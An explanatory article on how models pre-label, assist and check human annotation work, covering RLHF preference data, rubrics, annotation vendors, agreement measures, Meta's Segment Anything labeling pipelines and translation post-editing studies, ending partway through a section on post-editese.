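# Model pre-labeling and automated quality control in commercial data annotation

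## How human-labeled training data is made and where models enter

Data annotation means attaching labels, ratings or written answers to data used to train or test machine-learning models. Annotators are the people paid to do this. For a long time they mostly did simple tagging of pictures and text. Developers of large language models also need examples of good answers and judgments about which of several answers is better. They buy much of this from vendors, companies that recruit annotators and sell their work.

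Companies now use models in this work. In pre-labeling, a model produces a label, rating or draft before a person works on the item. Annotators can also consult a model while they work, or a model can check what they submit. The industry still sells the product as "human data", but how much human judgment it contains depends on when a model was used and what model output the annotator saw.

### From a prompt to a training set

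The standard recipe goes back to InstructGPT, a model OpenAI built shortly before ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps. The types of data it required are still in use, though the model itself is long obsolete.

A user might write: "My landlord is keeping my deposit because of scuffed paint. Write a short email asking for it back." An annotator can write the email, and the prompt and response together make a demonstration. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer adjusts the model to make it more likely to produce that response. Ouyang and colleagues had about 13,000 training prompts for this step.

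Writing takes time, and a demonstration doesn't show the model what makes another answer worse. So the annotator may instead read two emails that a model has written. Email A is polite but cites a tenancy law that does not exist. Email B argues that scuffs are ordinary wear and tear. The annotator picks B, and the two emails and the recorded choice form a preference pair. An annotator who judges outputs like this is usually called a rater. OpenAI's annotators ranked four to nine responses at a time, which is an efficient way to collect pairs because ranking four responses gives 6 pairs and ranking nine gives 36.

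The developer then trains a reward model on the pairs. This is a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. For the pair above, training tries to make the following quantity small:

−log σ( r(B) − r(A) )

Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The gap between the two scores represents the log odds that an annotator would prefer B. A gap of zero means even odds, and a gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the annotator would prefer B.

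The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the language model toward answers that score well. No person reads these answers during training. InstructGPT's reward model learned from rankings on 33,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning then used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Any pattern in the annotators' choices, including a habit they picked up from a tool, therefore spreads to text that no annotator saw.

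A good deal of paid expert work now goes into a different product, the rubric: a written list of criteria for judging a response. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the usual way to turn one into a reward, which is a weighted sum:

reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

Each s is the score on one criterion, and each w is that criterion's weight. For the landlord email, an expert might write four yes-or-no criteria: it asks for the deposit back (weight 0.3), it argues that scuffs are normal wear (0.2), it cites no invented law (0.4), and it stays under 150 words (0.1). Email A cites an invented law but meets the other three criteria, so it scores 0.6. Email B is slightly over the word limit but meets the other three, so it scores 0.9.

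During training, a model typically decides whether each response meets each criterion. In an experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), experts had curated the criteria for 402 prompts, an average of 7.44 per prompt, and a Gemini model did all the checking for about $12 over 50 training steps. The trained model's mean score on validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, though the researchers had used those same prompts to pick the best checkpoint. *Rubricon* (2026) has a model write the criteria too. A small model trained on health questions with its rubrics did better than one trained with rubrics from a rival automatic method. Expert-written rubrics were used only for the final evaluation. A rubric can therefore bring a lot of human judgment into training or hardly any, depending on whether experts or a model wrote it.

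### Who does the work

*Model-in-the-Loop (MILO)* (Wang, Stevens and colleagues, 2024) describes the division of labor at Meta, which is fairly representative of the industry. Annotators do most of the production work. Auditors, who are experienced annotators with special training and generally higher pay, check it. Researchers write the guidelines and the criteria for grading annotators' work (confusingly, also called rubrics). The researchers typically belong to the organization developing the model, while vendors often employ the annotators and auditors.

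After the annotator chooses between the two landlord emails, an auditor grades the submission. If the grade is below the researchers' threshold, the submission goes back to the annotator and stays out of the data the developer downloads. Otherwise, it joins the training set. Vendors may also mix in gold items, which have trusted answers, to test whether annotators are paying attention.

Work can reach annotators in several ways. The vendor micro1 describes a traditional pipeline in which the developer sends a batch of data and gets labels back at the end of the project. In a second arrangement, the developer keeps its model online so annotators can converse with it and try to provoke a known fault. In a third, which runs continuously, the current model generates tasks, annotators complete them, and the labels go back into training almost immediately.

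Much of the money in this market now goes to specialists. Mercor, which began as a recruiting platform in 2023, is the most visible example. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) describes doctors, lawyers and social workers among the tens of thousands of experts Mercor places on part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature on such workers, describes a contractor who joins several hundred people writing questions a user might ask, then an ideal answer, then a detailed list of what makes the answer ideal. Each task takes hours, and other workers then review it.

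Developers have shifted their own staff in the same direction. In September 2025, xAI laid off about 500 generalist "tutors", a third of its annotation team, and said it would expand its specialist roles, according to The Week's *Elon Musk-led xAI fires around 500 Grok AI trainers* (2025). But Mercor was still recruiting generalists in late 2026. *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* (Horgan, 2026) reproduces an email the company sent to the science writer John Horgan, offering work for "generalists" who write prompts and reference answers and grade model output.

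Pay varies widely. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) covers the high end. At the low end, the 160 US data workers surveyed for Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reported a median of $15 an hour, and 87% said they regularly get tasks they aren't adequately trained for. Workers in that position have an obvious reason to rely on a suggested label when they are shown one.

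In November, Foody (2026) announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that investors had valued Mercor at $20 billion, and said its network included more than five million experts. About 30,000 of them work in a given week, according to a company figure reported by 凤凰网. Riley (2026) reports in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation* that annualized revenue passed $2 billion in June and that most of the work so far has been for frontier labs. Snorkel AI had a smaller funding round in September, at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*.

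Chinese vendors are following about half a year behind. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese business article, describes demand moving from tagging to complete tasks, simulated software environments where models can practice, and automatic checks on the results. Buyers have begun to measure whether the datasets they purchase improve their models, and have blacklisted vendors whose data was very poor. The article also relays reports of experts putting their names on synthetic data, which would make the "expert" label nearly meaningless.

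Vendors have a financial reason to use models of their own. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. Its gross margin was about 27% last year, and it expects 56% by 2030. Mercor attributes the expected increase to scale and a changing mix of business, but replacing paid hours with model calls would also raise the margin. Foody says the company already spends three times as much on running models as on employee salaries. The statement does not break down this spending, so it is unclear how much of it is for work on the data itself.

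### Three points of entry, three kinds of label

A model can enter the labeling process before the annotator starts, while they work, or after they submit. At Meta, Wang and colleagues built tools for all three stages and tested them with professional annotators.

Before the annotator starts, the model receives the same item, with the guidelines in its prompt. Its output then appears on the annotator's screen. For the landlord emails, the output might be a preselected "B is better", a confidence score, or a sentence of explanation.

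While the person works, the model responds on request. An annotator who has to write the email asks the model for a draft and then revises it. Meta's system saves both versions, so they can be compared later to see how much the person changed.

After an annotator submits work, a model reviewer grades it against the written quality criteria and either accepts it or returns it. Even if the annotator worked alone until then, the reviewer affects the data because it determines which judgments are accepted and which the annotator has to reconsider.

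Three terms keep the results apart:

- An **unassisted label** comes from a person who saw no model output on the question being answered.
- A **model-assisted label** is one that a person gave, accepted or edited after seeing a model's suggestion.
- A **model-generated label** is one that no person checked individually.

Because of the words "on the question being answered", a choice between the two landlord emails is unassisted if the annotator had no hint about which was better, even though a model wrote both. If the screen had B already selected, the choice is model-assisted, even if the annotator read both emails carefully and would have picked B anyway. A label that an annotator changes after a model reviewer sends it back is also model-assisted. An annotator can always open a chatbot in another window, so the vendor may record a model-assisted label as unassisted.

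Outsiders cannot use developers' public documents to sort training data in this way. The system card for Anthropic's Claude 4 models, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, mentions data from labeling services and paid contractors. The later card for Claude Opus 4.8 adds, in a passage reproduced by ConductAtlas, that workers on outside platforms do preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists "preference data" and, under a separate heading, synthetic data from language models. It has no heading for human-labeled data and does not specify whether people, models or both produced the preferences.

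### Measuring agreement

For most of these items nobody can look up the right answer, so developers check whether people agree. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two annotators gave the same label. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. In an earlier OpenAI project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers themselves picked the same response out of four only about 60% of the time on some tasks.

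Percent agreement can mislead badly when one label is much more common than the others. Suppose two annotators each mark 100 responses as harmful or safe, with these results:

| | Second annotator: harmful | Second annotator: safe |
|---|---|---|
| **First annotator: harmful** | 0 | 5 |
| **First annotator: safe** | 5 | 90 |

Two annotators agree on 90 out of 100 items, but their labels are useless for finding harmful responses. Each annotator called five responses harmful, and they did not agree on any of them.

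Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much agreement would arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each annotator labels 95% of items "safe". If they labeled at random at those rates, both would say "safe" on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of items and both would say "harmful" on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, so chance agreement is 90.5%. Their observed agreement is 90%, which gives a kappa of (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at the chance rate, so these two agreed slightly less often than expected by chance. If each had labeled half the items "harmful", chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same observed agreement would have given a kappa of 0.8.

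The correction also makes the two OpenAI figures easier to compare. If every response is equally likely to win, chance agreement is 50% with two options and 25% with four. Then 72.6% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45 and 60% to about 0.47, so the two groups agreed to a similar degree, and neither value is high. Careful people often disagree about which answer is better, so a suggestion can sway their choice without the result being clearly wrong. This effect of a suggestion on a person's judgment is called anchoring.

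Kappa does not correct for anchoring, because its chance term is calculated as if the two annotators judged independently. If both see the same pre-filled labels on 100 items, 30 of them labeled "harmful", and accept every label, observed agreement is 100% and kappa is exactly 1, whether or not they read the items.

Agreement among annotators, the usual evidence of label quality, is weakest where a model has taken part in the labeling. People who saw the same suggestion may agree because of it, so high agreement cannot show how much the labels still reflect human judgment. Finding out requires a comparison with unassisted labels on the same items, which takes up the hours that pre-labeling was supposed to save.

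## Models that propose boxes and masks for people to check

Model-assisted labels are easiest to compare with unassisted ones in image annotation, because a second annotator can draw the same object from scratch and a computer can measure how much the two drawings differ. Over about ten years, university and industry researchers have shifted much of the annotators' work from drawing objects to checking model proposals, and Meta has since used models to do much of the checking.

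An annotator marks an object with either a bounding box, the smallest upright rectangle that contains it, or a mask, which follows its outline pixel by pixel. The usual measure of agreement between two boxes or two masks is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area that both cover / area that at least one covers

Boxes that match exactly have an IoU of 1, and boxes that don't overlap have an IoU of 0. Shifting one of two matching boxes sideways by a third of its width lowers their IoU to 0.5.

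### Answering yes or no

Drawing a good box is slow. Annotators for ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photos, took about 26 seconds per box, or 42 seconds including quality control. Papadopoulos, Uijlings and colleagues (2016), in *We don't need no bounding-boxes*, trained a detector without asking anyone to draw. They started with 3,550 photos whose labels gave the kinds of object present but not their locations. The process then ran in a loop:

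1. An algorithm that has only those labels guesses one box for each kind of object in each photo.
2. An annotator sees the box and a word such as "dog", and presses one key for yes or another for no. The answer should be yes if the box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the box a careful person would draw.
3. The researchers retrain the detector on the accepted boxes only.
4. The new detector proposes another box wherever the annotator said no, and the loop returns to step 2.

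A "no" also helps narrow the search for the true box. If a rejected box has an IoU below 0.5 with the true box, the program can delete every candidate whose IoU with the rejected box is 0.5 or more, because none of them can be the true box. In simulations, retraining alone raised the share of correctly located objects from 43% to 82%, and retraining combined with deleting candidates raised it to 95%.

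Five human annotators took 1.6 seconds per check. After a total of 5.8 hours, they had correct boxes for 83% of the objects. Drawing the boxes at the ImageNet speeds would have taken 33 to 53 hours, which is the basis for the paper's claim of a 6- to 9-fold saving. The ratio is rough because nobody timed the same five people drawing boxes.

The resulting detector scored 45% on mean average precision, a standard measure that rewards finding objects and penalizes false alarms. A detector trained on drawn boxes for the same photos scored 51%, but those boxes took much longer to produce. Drawing boxes for the same 5.8 hours that checking took would have produced a detector that scored only 30% to 33%.

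The researchers also asked annotators to say what was wrong with a bad box (for example, that it held only part of the object). This required fewer checks, but each took 2.4 seconds, so the total time rose to 7.7 hours, and the detector was no better.

The annotators were a little lenient, giving an incorrect yes 14.8% of the time and an incorrect no 8.5% of the time. Most of their errors were on borderline boxes, and 48% involved objects that filled less than a tenth of the photo. These mistakes did little harm to the detector. More seriously, the scheme produced only one box per kind of object per photo, so in a picture of six dogs, five would have no box.

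### Open Images and the price of a check

Google used the method for Open Images, a public dataset with 15.4 million boxes around 600 kinds of object. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (Kuznetsova, Rom and colleagues, 2018) describes how models made suggestions at two points. Image classifiers first proposed words for each photo, such as "guitar" or "zebra", and people confirmed or rejected each word. Annotators then boxed every object that matched a confirmed word. They produced about 10% of the training boxes by answering yes or no to a detector's proposals. Google required an IoU of at least 0.7 and allowed up to four proposals per object.

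Annotators had to learn how to check boxes. In the first practice round, they accepted 15% of boxes that barely touched the object. After three rounds with regular feedback, they accepted fewer than 4% of poor boxes (those with an IoU between 0.3 and 0.6).

In production, a check took 3.5 seconds. Annotators accepted 48% of the first detector's top proposals and 70% of the final detector's. Counting rejections and objects for which all proposals failed, each accepted box cost 8.5 seconds, compared with 25.5 seconds for drawing one in ImageNet. The arithmetic is simple:

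time per accepted box = time per check / share of checks that end in a yes

Checking took 3.5 seconds per proposal and 8.5 seconds per box, so about 41% of checks ended in a yes (3.5 / 8.5). Because drawing a box took 25.5 seconds, proposals save time if annotators accept more than 14% of them (3.5 / 25.5).

Extreme clicking then made drawing faster. The annotator clicks the topmost, bottommost, leftmost and rightmost points of the object, and the software fits the box. Drawing a box this way took 7.4 seconds, which raised the break-even point to 47%. Google switched to extreme clicking for the remaining 13.1 million training boxes because it took about the same time as checking, was easier to deploy and gave more accurate boxes. The time that model assistance saves always depends on the unassisted method it is compared with, and published comparisons often use a slow one.

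Google also measured what the proposals had done to the boxes. Annotators redrew 1% of the checked boxes without seeing the originals, and the average IoU between old and new was 0.77. When two people each drew the same object, it was 0.87. For boxes of equal size, that is the difference between a sideways shift of 13% and one of 7%. Detectors trained on the two versions of the same boxes performed almost identically, so the lost precision did not matter for that purpose. The test covered roughly 15,000 boxes, or about 31 hours of work at 7.4 seconds each. A comparison with unassisted labels can be quite cheap if a sample is enough. (Open Images also records which method produced each box, which made such comparisons possible for outsiders.)

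### From clicks to a billion masks

Masks take much longer to draw than boxes. Annotators for COCO, an earlier dataset, needed about a minute and a half per mask. With Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM), an annotator clicks on an object a few times and the model outlines it. *Segment Anything* (2023) describes a three-stage process in which annotators used the model to make masks and Meta used those masks to improve the model.

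In the first stage of labeling data for Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM), professional annotators clicked on points inside and outside each object, then fixed the outline with a brush and eraser. They worked from the most prominent object to the least and could move to the next photo once a mask took more than 30 seconds. Meta retrained SAM six times on the results. The annotators produced 4.3 million masks, and the average time per mask fell from 34 to 14 seconds. There was no control group working with the old model, so some of the speedup may have come from practice.

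In the second stage, the model filled in the masks it was confident about, and annotators added the missing ones. The average time per new mask returned to 34 seconds because the remaining objects were small or obscure and therefore harder to mask. This stage added 5.9 million masks and raised the average number per photo from 44 to 72, including the automatic ones.

The third stage was fully automatic. The program placed a grid of 1,024 points on each photo and prompted SAM to outline the objects at each point, including parts of larger objects. It kept masks that the model scored as accurate and that barely changed when the cutoff for including a pixel moved slightly, then removed duplicates. This produced 1.1 billion masks across 11 million photos. The released dataset contains only these automatic masks, although the model had been trained on millions of masks that people made with a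 model's help.

To check quality, Meta sampled 500 photos with about 50,000 masks and asked professional annotators to improve every mask. The original and corrected masks had an IoU above 0.9 in 94% of cases. Mintun and colleagues compare this with earlier estimates that two human annotators agree at an IoU of 0.85 to 0.91. That comparison favors the model because the annotators started from its masks, could leave them unchanged, and used SAM itself for the corrections. The 94% figure shows how rarely professionals saw a large error to fix, but not how closely the model's masks would match masks drawn from scratch. It also leaves out objects that had no mask. A model trained on the automatic masks alone was nearly as good as one trained on the masks from all three stages, which is better evidence of the automatic masks' quality.

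### Carrying a mask through a video

Video takes more work to label than a still image because the object needs a mask in every frame. In *SAM 2*, Ravi, Gabeur and colleagues (2024) timed three methods in a controlled experiment. Annotators took 37.8 seconds per frame when they outlined the object in each frame with the original SAM. They took 7.4 seconds when a new model carried the first mask forward and they remade it in frames where it was wrong. With the full SAM 2, which kept a memory of the object, they could usually fix a bad frame with a click or two. They took 4.5 seconds per frame with this method and edited 19% of frames.

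A separate group of annotators then judged each tracked object as satisfactory or not, and unsatisfactory ones went back for more work. SAM 2 also proposed objects by itself. Of these, 451,700 passed the same check and entered the dataset, more than twice as many as annotators had made.

To measure quality, Ravi and colleagues compared masks made with SAM 2 to masks from the slow method. The IoU was above 0.75 for every large object but only 72.8% of small ones. The slow method was also model-assisted, so the experiment has no unassisted baseline. Meta nevertheless went back to the slow method for its validation and test data, to limit any bias in favor of SAM 2.

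### SAM 3 and the model that checks

Until this point, people had looked at either every label or none. For SAM 3, released in November 2025, Meta used models to decide which labels a person needed to see. SAM 3 takes a short phrase such as "striped cat" and finds every matching object in an image or video, so its training data must record what objects are as well as where they are. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) describe in *SAM 3* how Meta made that data.

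Given a photo of a café terrace, one model writes a caption, and another extracts phrases such as "red umbrella" and "wooden chair". A third model discards phrases for things that can't be outlined, such as "middle". The system also adds phrases for things that are probably absent but easily confused with something in the photo, such as "red awning", and keeps those that the current version of SAM 3 wrongly detects. In the main training set, 88.5% of the image-phrase pairs name something that is not in the image.

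SAM 3 then proposes masks for each phrase. Two checks follow:

- **Mask verification.** Does this mask show a red umbrella, and does it fit well? The checker accepts or rejects each mask separately.
- **Exhaustivity verification.** Do the accepted masks cover every red umbrella in the photo?

If an umbrella in a photo has no mask, the photo goes to an annotator, who adds one by clicking with the original SAM. Annotators can also reject a phrase as too vague.

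At first, people did both checks. Meta then fine-tuned Llama 3.2, a language model that accepts images, on their decisions. The model receives a shortened version of the guidelines and the photo with the mask highlighted, and it learns to pick the same multiple-choice answer as the human checker. People verified 4.3 million image-phrase pairs in the first phase. The next phase added 122 million, with models doing much of the checking.

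To test these verifiers, Carion and colleagues used items that several people had reviewed. They set one person's answer aside and treated the majority of the others as correct. On masks, the model's answer matched the majority 77.7% of the time, and the single person's answer matched it 75.0% of the time. On exhaustivity, the model scored 81.1% and the person 81.8%. The models were about as good as one trained annotator, who disagreed with the majority on a quarter of the masks.

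The researchers also timed four ways of annotating the same photos of food and drink:

| How the work was done | Phrase present | Phrase absent | Average for the usual mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| People made all masks, with no proposals | 236 s | 71 s | 90 s |
| People started from SAM 3's masks | 205 s | 70 s | 86 s |
| People did the two checks and the correction as separate tasks | 207 s | 30 s | 50 s |
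| Models did the two checks, and people corrected | 152 s | 6 s | 23 s |

Adding model verifiers cut the average from 50 to 23 seconds, which is the doubled throughput that Meta reports. Showing annotators the proposed masks saved only 4 seconds out of 90 by itself, while splitting the job into quick checks saved much more. About three quarters of the time saved by the verifiers came from phrases for things that weren't in the picture. People were slow to check these because they often had to look up an unfamiliar food before they could say it was absent.

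Carion and colleagues conclude from the verifiers' accuracy scores that quality was similar in all four arrangements, but they do not compare the finished masks. The inference is weak in this test because neither SAM 3 nor the verifiers had trained on food and drink. The researchers report elsewhere that the exhaustivity verifier is typically worse than people on a new kind of image until it has seen a few thousand examples.

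Proposals slowed down video annotation. Annotators who started with only the phrase spent 2,307 seconds, about 38 minutes, on each video-phrase pair. Those who first checked and corrected SAM 3's proposals spent 3,221 seconds, or 40% longer. They also marked 9% more objects (1,860 against 1,700), apparently because the proposals drew attention to things that people working alone had overlooked. The time per object was still about 27% higher, so a company would choose this method to label objects more completely rather than to save time.

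Meta calls the main image dataset "high quality", although models rather than people verified some of its items. A separate set of 1.4 billion masks had no human involvement. In one experiment, the researchers kept all food and drink data out of training, then added it back in three forms: raw proposals, proposals that models had checked, and proposals that people had checked and corrected. Raw proposals helped a little. With enough data, the model-checked version caught up with the human version, provided that half of the training mix was high-quality data from other subjects. Without that mix, the model-checked version fell further behind, mainly because nobody had added the objects that the proposals missed.

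### Why a mask is easier to check than an opinion

If a mask cuts off a dog's tail, the annotator can quickly see the error and fix it with a click. The dog's outline doesn't depend on the suggestion, so a second person can draw it later and measure the difference. Most importantly, judging a box took 1.6 seconds in the first experiments, while drawing one took about 26, so an annotator can save a lot of time and still look properly at every item.

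A choice between two responses has none of these properties. To check a preselected "B is better" on the landlord emails, the annotator has to read and compare both emails, just as they would without the suggestion, so it saves only one click. If annotators become much faster when a preference is already filled in, they are probably reading less. If they accept a wrong suggestion, nothing on the screen looks out of place.

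Image labels are partly a matter of opinion too. People differ on whether a mirror includes its frame, and Google found that annotators in some parts of the world took "human hand" to include the whole arm. Checking works better for an object's outline than for its name. When an expert examined more than 26,000 Open Images boxes, 97.7% were correct, but 86% of the boxes labeled "bidet" had the wrong name (most showed toilets), as did 55% of those labeled "cello". Annotators had confirmed these labels after a classifier suggested them, and it is unknown how many would have written "bidet" on their own.

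### Objects that nobody proposed

When a model proposes a false box, the annotator can see it and reject it. Mumuni and Mumuni (2024), in *Segment Anything Model for automated image data annotation*, studied Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from a written description. It often draws a box even when the described object is absent. Most of these false boxes were very large, so a simple size filter removed them. When a model misses an object, there is no box to filter or check.

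Two experts went through 100 photos from Open Images and listed every object from the dataset's 600 categories that had no box. The dataset's labels covered only 43% of the categories present, or 59% if tiny and mostly hidden objects are left out. Once a category had a confirmed label, however, annotators boxed 98.2% of its objects. They were never asked about many of the missing categories because the classifiers hadn't proposed them.

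Such gaps can mislead a model in training. If a zebra has no label and the developer treats unlabeled areas as background, the detector learns to ignore zebras. Kuznetsova and colleagues therefore treat unchecked categories as unknown and separately record the categories that people confirmed were absent. Using these confirmed absences clearly improved their classifiers when there was a lot of training data.

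People working alone also miss objects because they tend to choose prominent ones. Meta added SAM 2's automatic proposals partly to cover the rest. Asking people to label whatever the model missed, as in the second stage of Segment Anything, also helps, but it costs more per object and works only if annotators search the whole image and don't assume that the prefilled masks are complete.

SAM 3's exhaustivity check catches a third red umbrella when SAM 3 found only two, but it cannot catch a bicycle behind the tables if no model proposed the word "bicycle". Meta widened the range of phrases by drawing on the text that accompanies web images and on a catalog of 22.4 million concepts. Models now do most of the exhaustivity checking, which is the harder job to audit. When SAM 3 and the verifier both miss an umbrella, the photo never reaches a person, and the training data records the masks as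 complete.

People can find these errors only if they annotate the image without seeing the model's output. Three annotators did this separately for the benchmark that tests SAM 3 on images, so their masks can reveal objects, such as umbrellas, that the model missed. But they looked only for objects named in phrases chosen for them, many by a captioning model, so the test doesn't cover objects that the phrases leave out.

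## What translators' editing of machine output showed

Annotators for language models mostly produce text, which is harder to check than a mask. Translators have the longest record of correcting machine-drafted text, a practice they have called post-editing and have done for more than sixty years. Researchers have measured how a draft affects speed, errors and wording by giving one person a sentence with a draft and another person the same sentence without one.

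### Early programs

In 1958, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, outlined one of the first plans for post-editing. A computer would translate Russian scientific articles, and an editor would correct the English with the help of codes showing the grammatical role of every word. The editor had to know English grammar and the technical vocabulary, but not Russian. RAND gave up the program in the early 1960s, according to Koponen (2016), in *Is machine translation post-editing worth the effort?*

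The US Air Force and Euratom, the European nuclear agency, also used post-editing in the 1960s. In 1966 a US committee known as ALPAC concluded that post-editing was not worth the effort compared with ordinary translation, which was part of the reason American funding ended. The European Union and the Pan-American Health Organization were among the organizations that adopted post-editing from the 1970s onward. In a survey of 438 people in the translation business, published in 2015, 30% used machine translation, and 38% of those users always had the output edited.

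RAND's idea of using editors who can't read the original did not work well. Koponen describes a 2010 experiment in which such editors produced a fluent and accurate sentence only 26% to 35% of the time, depending on the language and the system. Without the source text, an editor can make a sentence read smoothly but can only guess whether it is accurate.

### Measuring the work

Researchers record how long editors take, what they type, and how far the final text differs from the draft. The usual measure of the difference is the edit rate:

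edit rate = fewest edits that turn the draft into the final text / words in the final text

Inserting, deleting or replacing a word counts as one edit, as does moving a word or phrase. If a final sentence has 25 words and differs from the draft by 5 edits, the edit rate is 5/25, or 0.20.

*The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation* (Green, Heer and Manning, 2013) gives an example in which the machine translated "train" in "loss of train of thought" into French as the word for a railway train. The translator replaced "d'un train" with "du fil" (French speakers lose the thread) and changed the subject and verb from singular to plural. The passage had 11 words and needed 4 edits, or 0.36 edits per word.

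The edit rate leaves out most of what happens along the way. Sanchez-Torron and Koehn (2016), in *Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editor Productivity*, logged nine professionals as they edited Spanish translations of English news. Four of them show the problem:

| Translator | Edit rate | Insertions and deletions made, per word | Seconds per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 4 | 0.50 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
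| No. 8 | 0.51 | 7.6 | 6.3 |
| No. 6 | 0.37 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| No. 7 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 6.4 |

The final texts of translators 4 and 8 differed equally from the machine drafts, but translator 8 did twice as much typing and deleting and took twice as long, apparently because they rewrote sentences several times. Translator 7 changed little but was the slowest of the nine, and left the editing window more than 100 times per text, probably to look things up. A company that stored only drafts and final texts would see almost no difference between translators 6 and 7. A low edit rate is therefore weak evidence that the draft was good or that the editor was careless.

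### Speed and quality

At the software company Autodesk, twelve professional translators translated 74% more words per hour when they edited machine drafts than when they worked without them, though the gain varied a lot from person to person. The company's own reviewers found more sentences that needed correction in the unassisted translations. Two other studies that Koponen surveyed found no significant gain in speed. Their participants were trainees or had never edited machine translations before.

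Green and colleagues ran a better-controlled test. They hired 16 self-described professional translators each for Arabic, French and German. Everyone translated the same 27 sentences from English Wikipedia, some from scratch and the rest starting from a Google Translate draft, which they could delete. The researchers randomly chose which sentences came with a draft.

Translators worked faster with drafts in all three languages. Online raters compared the translations of each sentence in pairs, and the edited drafts ranked higher in all three, with the weakest evidence for German. Green and colleagues suspect that the German group cared more about speed than quality. Translators received about $50 for the whole job, so those who finished sooner earned more per hour.

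The drafts also changed how people worked. Translators starting from scratch read, typed and then revised. With a draft they typed less and paused for longer, and their final texts were closer to Google's wording than the ones written from scratch. Because the assignment was random, this is good evidence that the draft caused the resemblance. Translation researchers call the effect priming, and it is a form of anchoring. (One translator praised the suggestions as far better than Google's, not knowing where they came from.)

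Sanchez-Torron and Koehn varied the quality of the drafts by building nine translation systems, each trained on half as much data as the one before, from 14.7 million sentences down to 57,000. The systems scored between 24.9 and 30.4 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences in the output also appear in a human reference translation of the same text. Each additional BLEU point cut editing time by 0.16 seconds per word, or 3% to 4%.

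Weak drafts also left more errors in the final text, although the translators had instructions to reach full human quality. With the weakest system, 32 of 135 edited sentences fell below a common industry threshold, compared with 15 of 132 for the strongest. The pattern is not very firm, since the only statistically significant gap was between the weakest system and a mid-range one. Still, editors spent the most time on the worst drafts and did not remove the extra errors.

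Those were older, statistical systems. *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test with 13 neural systems and 15 professional translators working from English into Czech. The translators received some documents with no draft, and others with a finished human translation that looked like the other drafts.

Translating from scratch took 6.0 seconds per word, while editing machine output took 5.8 seconds on average across the 13 systems. With six of the systems, editing was slower than translating from scratch. Each extra BLEU point was associated with 0.04 more seconds per word across all the systems, but with 0.51 fewer seconds among the best eight. The experiment was too noisy to settle the matter. Each system's eight documents went to eight different editors, so one slow person could shift a system's average.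 The logged times also included breaks (one word apparently took 25 minutes), so the researchers had to choose a cutoff. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a better model will make annotators faster. Zouhar and colleagues mention earlier work suggesting that very fluent drafts can be more demanding to edit, presumably because their errors are harder to notice.

Editors also changed the human translation. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, their version scored 0.90 against the unedited translation, compared with an average of 0.75 for machine drafts. Some edits to any draft are probably a matter of taste, so an edited sentence did not necessarily contain an error.

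A second group of 17 professionals then reviewed the edited documents and were told to fix only true errors. The researchers slipped in some raw output from one of the systems. The reviewers marked more serious errors in it than in the edited texts but changed it little, leaving a similarity of 0.92 to the original. The first group, whose job was to edit, had changed the same system's drafts much more, leaving a similarity of 0.80. How much editors change a draft seems to depend on their instructions as well as on the draft's quality.

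### Paying for edits

Agencies often pay editors by the hour or on a sliding scale first used with translation memories, which are databases of earlier translations. On this scale, translators earn less for a sentence when the database already holds a close match. Agencies that apply the same discount to machine drafts assume a time saving that a particular editor may not get.

If an agency pays 30% less per word for editing than for translation, an editor with Autodesk's average gain, 74% more words per hour, earns 22% more per hour than from translating (1.74 × 0.7 = 1.22). An editor with the Czech experiment's average gain, about 3%, earns 28% less (1.03 × 0.7 = 0.72). The second editor can make up the loss only by spending less time on each sentence, and the quickest way to do that is to accept the machine's output unchanged.

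Green and colleagues, Sanchez-Torron and Koehn, and Zouhar and colleagues all paid fixed sums or normal professional rates, so their experiments cannot show how much less carefully editors work at a discounted rate. That pay also gave editors less reason to hurry than a discounted rate would, so the quality results may not carry over to cheaper work.

Paying translators by the number of changes would reward unnecessary edits, and translators 6 and 7 would earn about the same although one of them worked more than twice as long. Koponen points out more generally that the number of changes may not reflect the effort involved.

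### Post-editese

Error counts don't capture changes in style. Translations tend to be simpler and more uniform than texts originally written in the same language, and they keep traces of the source language. Linguists call this translationese. In *Post-editese*, Toral (2019) examined whether editing a machine draft makes translationese stronger, using existing collections of news and subtitles in five translation directions.

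One of the measures is the type-token ratio, which captures variety of vocabulary:

type-token ratio = number of different words / total number of words

"The dog chased the cat" has five words, four of them different, so its ratio is 0.8. Longer texts repeat common words, so they score much lower. The human translations in these collections scored between 0.14 and 0.31.

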